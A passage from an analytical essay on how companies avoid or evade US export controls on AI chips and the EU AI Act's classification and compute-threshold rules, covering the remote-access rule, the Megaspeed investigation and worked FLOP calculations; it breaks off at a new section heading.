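In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced changes to its 2022 rule and presented them as closing loopholes, according to the trade publication *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) dropped transfer speed as a test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the limit by splitting the same computing power across smaller chips. Under the new rule, the A800 and H800 needed licences.

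After BIS fixed the measure that Nvidia had exploited in 2022, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits. The lower tier of controls on data-centre chips began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 was just over 1 per cent below that. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, so it is poor for training. But it has faster memory than the H100, and the new limits did not cover memory speed. Memory speed often matters more than computing power when a finished model answers users, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters from memory as it generates text.

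The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By August the government had reversed itself, and Nvidia had agreed to give it 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, citing possible security flaws that Nvidia said did not exist.

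President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales went further, since the H200 has more than six times the H20's computing power. In return the government would take a 25 per cent fee. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a BIS rule of January 2026 put the decision into effect by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed, the feature that made the H20 useful, below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

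Baker McKenzie, another law firm, lists the conditions for the easier review. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that the computing power it ships to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships of the same product for use in the United States. Nvidia could still design a chip just below the new limits, as it did before, but it would gain less because even an eligible chip needs a licence for a named buyer.

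Baker McKenzie also notes that the easier review does not cover sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, which officials still refuse by default. A company in Shanghai may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s at home than through its own office in Singapore.

### The doubt over foreign subsidiaries

The 2022 rule mainly restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company could have a subsidiary in Malaysia buy them and use them there. BIS ended this on 17 November 2023, when it began requiring sellers to get a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries, listed as Country Group D:5, include China.

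The doubt arose from a change in where the regulations placed the subsidiary duty. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Because a worldwide requirement covers Chinese subsidiaries, BIS moved the subsidiary duty for the most powerful chips from its own clause into the new one. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. That summer, the subsidiary duty was therefore in a section that the government had said it would largely ignore.

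BIS answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026). It wrote that the licence requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and that its promise not to enforce covered only what that rule had added. On this view, sellers had continuously needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country since November 2023.

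BIS has the stronger argument on the wording, since a duty from 2023 was not a new requirement in 2025. Its delay is harder to defend, because it could have said this in one sentence in May 2025 but issued the guidance only after companies had asked. Exporters could also have asked sooner, but a seller with a large order from a Chinese subsidiary had little reason to seek an answer that might force it to cancel the order. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, while a criminal conviction requires proof that the seller broke the law wilfully. A seller who relied in good faith on the 2025 announcement might therefore owe a fine, but a jury would probably not convict.

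The guidance gives no figure for what subsidiaries bought during that year. BIS evidently thought some had bought chips, because it pointed exporters to the procedure for disclosing their own violations. It also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". If BIS is right about the law, any unlicensed purchases were at least non-compliance, and they were evasion where the parties knew a licence was required and hid the parent company.

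The Bureau of Industry and Security has been less firm about ownership in its other rules. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign firms, to certain of their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the change suspended until 10 January 2027.

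### Renting chips that stay abroad

A company that rents computing power uses chips that stay in someone else's data centre. It sends its data and programs there over the internet, pays for the hours it uses, and downloads the results, which can include a trained model. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import.

BIS itself helped create this route. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

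The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applied at once and the public could comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another BIS rule that BIS did not write.

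The rule restricts rentals indirectly, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS decides applications case by case.

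The duty to get a licence can also arise after the sale. If a data centre in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, the owner or operator then needs a licence. Without this provision, a data centre could buy chips for one set of customers and rent them to another the next month.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS also requires suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. But a supplier that investigates properly and believes a good forgery does not have knowledge. Like end-user certificates, the rule still depends heavily on what the customer discloses.

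BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not see which task the chips are doing.

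### How much computing fits under the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the number that fits under the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

A data centre can therefore provide 759 H100s to Chinese customers without a licence under this control. Their combined TPP is 11,992,200, and one more chip would bring it over the limit, to 12,008,000. Operators usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so in practice they can provide 94 full servers. The number of chips allowed falls as each chip becomes more powerful. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a data centre can provide only 333 of them. A limit on the number of chips would have needed revision with each generation.

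DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. That would take about two months on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used and about five months on 759. A laboratory willing to wait could therefore train a model that was strong by the standards of late 2024 without crossing the threshold. The leading models of 2026 require far more computing, and for those the limit is a serious obstacle. Training for longer on fewer chips helps because BIS limits the size of the installation, whereas the EU's threshold for the largest AI models counts the total computation used in training.

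Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add together the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator has two linked sites in Japan and rents 500 H100s at each to the same Chinese company, it must count them as 1,000 H100s.

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Licence under this control |
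|---|---|---|
| One site with 500 H100s | 7,900,000 | Not needed |
| Two separate sites with 500 each | 7,900,000 at each | Not needed |
| Two linked sites with 500 each | 15,800,000 together | Needed |

If the sites are linked, the operator must get a licence, reduce the rental to 759 chips across both sites, or separate them. The test works well for training, because chips training one large model must exchange results, and separating the sites makes that difficult. It works less well for running finished models, because each user's question can go to a different site, so a company could serve its customers from several small sites that share no network. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm thinks Chinese laboratories may move training home and keep running their models abroad.

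Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and an operator that follows it may only be trying to keep its other customers out of the calculation. Separation would become avoision if it existed only on paper and the customer could still use the sites as one large installation.

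Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that they will be unable to buy more chips. This threat matters much less to a company that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out than to one that has to replace its hardware every few years.

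The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Officials will now see many orders before the chips leave. They did not in earlier cases where a false certificate named a Thai or Malaysian buyer. The list does not include Taiwan or Japan, although both appear in the alleged Super Micro scheme.

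### Megaspeed

All these rules require someone to know who owns a data centre and who its customers are. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how hard that can be. The US government has been investigating it since 2024 and took the unusual step of publishing a chronology, *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), an AP report published by ABC News, also covers Singapore's investigation and the company's corporate records.

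| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer registers in Singapore as 7Road International |
| March 2023 | The company becomes Megaspeed, and all its shares pass to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company |
| By November 2023 | Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is no longer listed as a director, and an entity owned by the Singaporean businessman James Tan holds her shares |
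| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible export violations |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens an investigation that includes possible false declarations about server purchases |
| May 2025 | US investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list, and US and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview Huang, its chief executive |
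| After June 2025 | The US Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| August 2025 | Huang leaves the company, according to Megaspeed |
| 16 November 2026 | The two US departments publish their chronology and announce no charge against Megaspeed |

Megaspeed is alleged to have got round US restrictions to supply Chinese companies with large quantities of advanced chips. The legal consequences depend on how it supplied them. If Megaspeed was an independent company that rented out chips in its own data centres, it may have done nothing unlawful before November 2026. If it was really the subsidiary of a Chinese company, its suppliers had needed licences since November 2023. If it sent the chips on to China without a licence, that was smuggling.

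These possibilities are hard to tell apart from outside because each would explain Megaspeed's large orders, its Chinese customers and the growth in its total assets, which rose about 90-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, to almost $3 billion. Honest cloud companies that bought Nvidia chips in 2024 could grow that fast because demand was enormous and each order was very expensive, though few other honest businesses do. An inspector could test the claim that the chips went to China by counting them and matching them to Megaspeed's purchases, but could not learn from the count who controlled the company.

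The corporate records do not settle that question either. Huang had given up her directorship and shares by November 2023, according to the records. Yet US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Singapore's government described her as the company's chief executive and chairperson at the time and one of its key controllers. Culper Research, a short seller, cited an employee who said she was still the boss. Short sellers profit when a company's share price falls, so that claim would deserve caution on its own, but it is consistent with both governments' descriptions. A supplier that looked up Megaspeed's shareholders would have found a Singaporean businessman and might reasonably have checked no further.

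Even proof that Huang ran the company would not prove a violation, because the subsidiary rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and a Chinese citizen can run a genuinely Singaporean business. The shareholders changed at about the time the rule took effect. That could be a coincidence, a lawful response to the rule or an attempt to hide the real owner, and the dates alone are not enough to establish which.

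Singapore's investigators suspected that Huang had given inaccurate information to play down her role, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime. Investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In their statement, the US departments promised to act on any criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Three weeks later, prosecutors alleged in the second Super Micro indictment that brokers had used other companies to hide orders meant for Megaspeed. Megaspeed is not among the three defendants, and the allegation has not been tested at trial.

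Megaspeed says that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that media claims about it lack verifiable evidence. It says it has cooperated with BIS inspections and hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation. Its statement did not address the specific allegations. Explaining where its chips are and who uses them would do more to answer the suspicion than a general denial, although a company under criminal investigation has good legal reasons to say little.

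### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

Wiley thinks US export controls did not stop data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies before November 2026. The 2009 and 2014 opinions and the new rule both support this view. BIS would have had less need to require a licence for rentals if one had already been required.

BIS presents the history differently. In the rule, it called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and pointed out that suppliers already needed a licence to export chips "for" companies based in China. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about earlier data-centre projects "significant but contestable", implying that clients might win a dispute over them but should prepare for one.

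Much may depend on how a court reads the word "for". Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips in 2024 to fulfil a single contract giving one Chinese company the use of all of them for as long as they lasted. A prosecutor could argue that the supplier exported the chips for the Chinese company and that the Malaysian one merely housed them. The Malaysian company would answer that it owned and operated the chips and sold a service that BIS had twice placed outside the regulations. That answer would be convincing if the company instead had dozens of customers who came and went, but weaker if the Chinese company had chosen the hardware, paid for it in advance and had the right to take it over.

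Other documents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offer some support to each side. The January 2026 rule on the H200 required licence applicants to list their remote users from China and several other countries. This shows that BIS already treated remote access as a security risk, but the requirement applied only to sellers who needed a licence anyway. In May 2025, BIS had also warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would train models for Chinese military or intelligence use. Because the warning was limited to those uses, it suggests that BIS thought ordinary commercial rentals were allowed.

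On the evidence so far, most commercial rentals before November 2026 were probably lawful. Many were also avoision, because they gave Chinese laboratories the computing power that the chip controls were meant to deny them. The legality of rental contracts that were effectively purchases is more doubtful, and a court may eventually have to decide which of them were lawful.

### The case for and against closing the route

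The main argument for the new rule is consistency. BIS restricts chips because of what people can do with them, and a model trained on rented chips in Malaysia is as useful to the Chinese military as one trained in Shenzhen. The United States can persuade a data centre to end a contract, but it cannot take back a model the customer has already downloaded. If rentals had stayed legal, the ban on shipments would have made computing less convenient for Chinese companies, but they could still have obtained it.

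Critics can point to the rule's cost, much of which falls on companies in other countries. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reported in late November that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chips was falling. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said that Asian data centres were trying to sell their capacity to customers in the United States. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Defenders of the rule can cite the same figures, because prices would hardly have moved if Chinese customers had been renting little.

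A further objection is that closing a lawful route makes the unlawful ones more attractive. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer rent 10,000 chips legally has more reason to pay a smuggler's prices for them. Rented chips also stay in countries where US officials can sometimes inspect them and where the operator can cut off a customer in minutes, while smuggled chips are permanently out of reach. This objection is strongest if BIS remains too small to catch many smugglers, because the gain from smuggling would rise while the chance of punishment stayed low.

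China's Commerce Ministry also objected, warning on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The United States also needs help from the countries where the data centres are, and some of those countries earn a lot from Chinese customers. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Such threats may persuade a country that depends on American chips to cooperate, but they could also lead it to look for another supplier.

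The consistency argument seems to me stronger than the objections for large training runs, where rented chips

 do most to defeat the purpose of the controls. It is weaker for running finished models, which need less computing in one place and are easier to move to China's own chips. Because BIS reviews applications case by case, it could still license rentals on condition that the operator identifies its customers, keeps records of their use and lets inspectors in.

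## Choosing a lighter category under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a company's duties according to the category its product belongs in, and in most cases the company itself decides which category that is. US chip controls, by contrast, apply to goods whose computing power officials can measure. The Act's definitions are often hard to apply, so a company can choose the wrong category by honest mistake. But companies have little reason to look for a mistake that saves them money by putting a product in a category with lighter duties.

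### How the Act assigns duties

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product people use, such as a hiring tool built on a model. The rules for models apply only to general-purpose ones, which can do many different tasks. The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, explain who has to follow these rules. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). An earlier Commission working paper had proposed 10²², according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The tenfold increase freed many smaller developers from the rules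 for general-purpose models without their having to do anything.

Companies that offer general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

Most of the Act's requirements for an AI system depend on whether it is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. High-risk systems need risk management, detailed records, human oversight and a formal check that they comply with the Act before they go on sale. Most other systems face few or no requirements.

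The last category is the company's role. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses the system in its work. Providers have most of the duties.

Much of this depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave the first assessment to the provider, supervised by national regulators called market surveillance authorities. Even a provider that admits its system is high-risk usually checks for itself whether the system complies. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. A regulator may therefore hear of a misclassified system only after it has harmed someone.

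### Three tiers of avoision

Yew and colleagues sort the possible ways of avoiding the Act into three tiers, by how much of it a company escapes. In the first, the company argues that the Act does not cover its product. In the second, it claims an exemption. In the third, it accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with fewer duties.

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores job applicants, and adds a reviewer who must confirm each score. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The vendor could argue that its product relies partly on a human and can do nothing without one, so it is not an AI system and falls outside the Act's scope. Yew and colleagues think this argument could work, and point to US medical software, where having a professional review the output can take a product outside the rules for medical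 devices.

The Act's wording makes the argument look weak. Its definition of an AI system covers "varying" levels of autonomy and lists recommendations among the outputs, and a recommendation normally has a human reader. The European Commission has since rejected a closely related argument, writing in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it exempted a system from those duties.

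Yew and colleagues call a second version of this move "reverse AI washing". The company embeds its model in ordinary rule-based software, which the Act excludes, and presents the whole product as a traditional program. For example, the model might assign a few labels to each application, which a fixed formula then converts into a score. Any bias in the labels carries over into the score. This version may be harder to detect than the version with a human reviewer, since a regulator would have to look inside the product to find the model.

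The Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company could try to claim the research exemption by letting ten hospitals use its software to rank emergency patients and calling the arrangement a study, while charging a fee and publishing nothing. Yew and colleagues compare such conduct with Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

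The hospital scheme would probably fail if a regulator examined it, because a paid service has a purpose besides research. Doing genuine research and letting the results pass into products is more likely to survive scrutiny. The same team often does both research and product development, and companies do not always know where a dataset came from. Yew and colleagues also object to companies that use the exemption to hoard talent and patents, then comply with the Act once they are ready to sell. That may harm competition, but it does not expose anyone to an unchecked product.

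The Act has limited exemptions for open-source releases. It does not apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to certain transparency duties. The developer of an open general-purpose model need not prepare the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but must in either case have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

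Yew and colleagues expect "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption but gives others little they can use. It might withhold documentation, restrict the licence, or release a model so expensive to run that few competitors can. They cite criticism that the Act never defines a free and open-source licence. For general-purpose models, though, the Act requires a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the parameters and information on the architecture. A company would have trouble meeting that test if its licence shut out competitors, but an enormous model released under a generous licence would pass.

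Suppose a vendor sells an office assistant that can summarise and compare documents, and its terms forbid use in hiring. An employer uses it to rank CVs anyway. Because this changes the system's intended purpose, Article 25 makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and the vendor stops being its provider. The provider's duties move from the company that built the tool to one that may know little about how it works. Yew and colleagues warn that vendors therefore have an incentive to be "unimaginative" about what customers will do.

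The European Commission's draft guidelines make this harder. They state that banning a use in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote it, and that limits on use must be clear and consistent across all materials. The law firm William Fry concludes that contractual exclusions "without coherent operational substance" will not protect vendors of general-purpose assistants. A vendor whose materials consistently exclude hiring is in a much better position, even if it suspects that some customers use the product for hiring anyway.

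In July 2026, EU lawmakers amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. If a customer becomes the new provider of an AI system, the original provider must now give it documentation, technical access and information about known failures, or risk a fine. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that consistently excludes high-risk uses therefore avoids both the provider's duties and the work of helping the customer meet them.

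A company can also try to reduce its duties by describing its product more broadly. The duties for general-purpose models are lighter in many respects than those for high-risk systems, so a company that sells to schools might call its product a general-purpose model with education as one of many uses. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

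### Deciding that a listed system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose purpose is listed in Annex III if the provider can show that the system does no more than one of four limited tasks. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current conditions, which the Omnibus left unchanged. The examples below come from the Commission's draft guidelines.

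| Condition | Use that could qualify | Use that would not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling the documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Pointing out contradictions in a completed report | Replacing the report's solution with a substantially different one |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones, for officials to review | Proposing the outcome of a live case |
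| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant laws and guidance | Recommending how to decide the case |

A system needs to meet only one of the conditions to be exempt from the high-risk category. The European Commission wants companies to read the conditions narrowly, but it does not require a separate finding that the system is safe, so a system that meets a condition can keep its exemption even if some risk remains. The exemption covers only the uses in Annex III, so a system that is high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a lift, does not qualify.

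Splitting a product into parts should not get it into a lighter category either. If one module sorts applications, another extracts facts and a third compares them, each might qualify on its own. But the Commission would judge them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It would do the same with AI agents that pass work to one another.

Any system whose purpose is listed in Annex III is high-risk if it profiles people, even when it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do a job is clearly profiling, but sorting people by age alone need not be, because it involves no judgement about them.

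The insurer in the hypothetical city would gain nothing under the EU Act from having its hiring tool rebuilt to recommend applicants instead of scoring them. The tool must still evaluate each applicant to choose whom to recommend, and recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market, give it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus would have abolished the registration. Lawmakers kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. A provider no longer has to summarise its grounds for the exemption or list the countries where it sells the system.

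The loss of the summary matters more. Outsiders will be able to see that a company has claimed, for example, the exemption for preparatory tasks, but not why it thinks the exemption applies. Only an authority that asks for the full assessment will learn the reasons. Rejected applicants, journalists and competitors often have the strongest motive to challenge a bad classification, and they will have less information to do it with. Companies seem to save little, since they must write the full assessment anyway.

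Like other registers, this one misses any provider that decides its system is not on the list. A cautious company that claims the exemption therefore exposes itself to more scrutiny than a bolder one with the same product.

If a national authority finds that a system was high-risk, it can order the provider to comply. It can also fine the provider for misclassifying the system to circumvent the rules, but that intent is hard to prove against a company with a plausible legal memo on file. Without proof, the company would probably keep what it had saved before the authority intervened (the b in the deterrence condition pF ≥ b) and owe only the cost of complying.

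### The training-compute threshold

For general-purpose models, the Act relies partly on a number. Officials presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers can estimate their total before training begins with a common approximation:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, or about 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about 4N more.

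A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data stays below the threshold:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴

With 17 trillion tokens it goes over:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) = 1.02 × 10²⁵

The model crosses the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer planning to use 17 trillion could cut its data by 3 per cent and stay below, probably with little effect on what the model can do. This resembles designing chips to fall just under an export limit, except that the developer only has to stop training a little earlier, not make a new product.

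The threshold is also a poor measure of ability. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count as N. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, although V3 was among the strongest open models of its time. The leading models of 2026 take far more computation, so their developers cannot realistically get under the threshold. Companies with efficient, medium-sized models are more tempted to try.

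A developer that reaches the threshold, or knows that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence.

Yew and colleagues also point to decentralised training, in which many devices each do part of the work. The total computing used may be very hard to measure, which could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold. That excuse is more believable from a volunteer project than from a company that pays for computing by the hour.

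### Distillation and later modification

Distillation can give a small "student" model much of the ability of a larger "teacher" while keeping the student's counted training compute low. Suppose the teacher is the model above, which has 100 billion parameters and took 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and its developer trains a 20-billion-parameter student on these and 8 trillion other tokens.

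| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student (6ND) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the teacher's text (2ND) | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Subtotal | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the teacher | 10.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total including the teacher's training | 11.8 × 10²⁴ |

One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the count of training compute, along with the main training run. The Commission's 2025 guidelines start from the same principle. The developer must therefore count the compute used to generate the teacher's text, but that amount is small. The student stays at 16 per cent of the threshold unless the teacher's own training counts too. Counting that training would close the gap, because almost every student of a large model would then cross the threshold, but it would also cover small models that pose little danger,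 such as one that learned only to summarise invoices.

The guidelines are firmer when a developer keeps training its own model. The Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the old, so the developer cannot restart the count by calling later training a modification.

Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. For the 100-billion-parameter model, one third is 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

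The rule exempts the thousands of companies that adapt existing models with a tiny fraction of that computation. But a third of the computation used to train a very large model is still a lot. A company could use as much computation to change this model as DeepSeek used to train V3 without becoming a provider. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less. If officials count each modification separately, several companies in succession could also each add just under a third without any of them becoming a provider. The original provider keeps its duties, but it ran its safety tests on the model it released, so users may learn little from them about the version they are running.

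The 2025 guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The Act's answers to circumvention

EU lawmakers expected companies to try to stay below the threshold, and gave the Commission the power to designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, abilities and reach, including how many businesses and people in the EU use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

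This power makes stopping just short of the threshold less attractive, because a model that turns out to be powerful and popular can end up with the same duties a little later. But the Commission has to notice the model and build a case, whereas a developer whose model reaches the threshold has to take the first step itself. A company that expects the Commission to be short of staff may still find it worthwhile to stay below. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves, which would affect every model near it.

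Lawmakers anticipated that companies might also move systems abroad, so the Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. For example, a New York company is still covered if it runs its hiring software on American servers and sends the scores to Paris.

Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might put a person between the AI system and its EU office. A recruiter in New York could read the system's scores, choose five candidates and send only their names to Paris. The company could then argue that the EU office used the recruiter's decision and not the system's output. A recital on the relevant provision mentions preventing circumvention and refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". A court would probably reject the argument if the recruiter had merely picked the five highest scores, but the case would be harder if the recruiter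 had interviewed people and changed the order.

Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric privacy did not apply to conduct on its remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

Yew and colleagues want lawmakers to state that adding a human reviewer or conventional software does not take a system outside the Act. They want technical standards to settle what counts as open source, which benchmarks are meaningful, and how to count computation in decentralised training. They suggest that independent bodies should assess risk instead of the companies themselves. They also raise other scholars' more drastic idea of renaming the law the "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" and extending it to conventional programs, though they think this may lack public support.

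The European Commission's draft guidelines partly make the first repair, in their passages on human reviewers and divided systems. Those passages are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

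Independent assessment would do the most to reduce self-classification, but lawmakers have not taken up the proposal, partly because there are still too few qualified assessors. The Omnibus had to postpone the high-risk duties partly because national governments were late in setting up the bodies that assess conformity. Random checks by regulators on systems that claim an exemption would need fewer experts and would at least provide some evidence for estimating p.

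### When avoidance is harmless or useful

Some companies that aim for a lighter category will make safer products. If a vendor removes the ranking function from its visa software so that it only files documents, it escapes the high-risk duties because the feature that made them necessary is gone. The conditions in Article 6(3) encourage this kind of avoidance. Similarly, a developer that publishes a useful model with full documentation gets a lighter burden in return for giving others something of value.

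Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes can produce "socially beneficial innovation". If a developer trains a smaller model partly to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, the model may also use less energy and cost less to run. Whether this is avoision depends on whether the smaller model is as dangerous as the larger one it replaces, which cannot be determined by counting operations.

Lawmakers also narrow categories on purpose. Under the Omnibus, software used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component. A manufacturer that relies on this rule for a machine's voice assistant is doing what lawmakers intended. They also specified that software whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, so the manufacturer could not rely on the rule for the software that stops the machine when someone gets too close.

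### What companies have done so far

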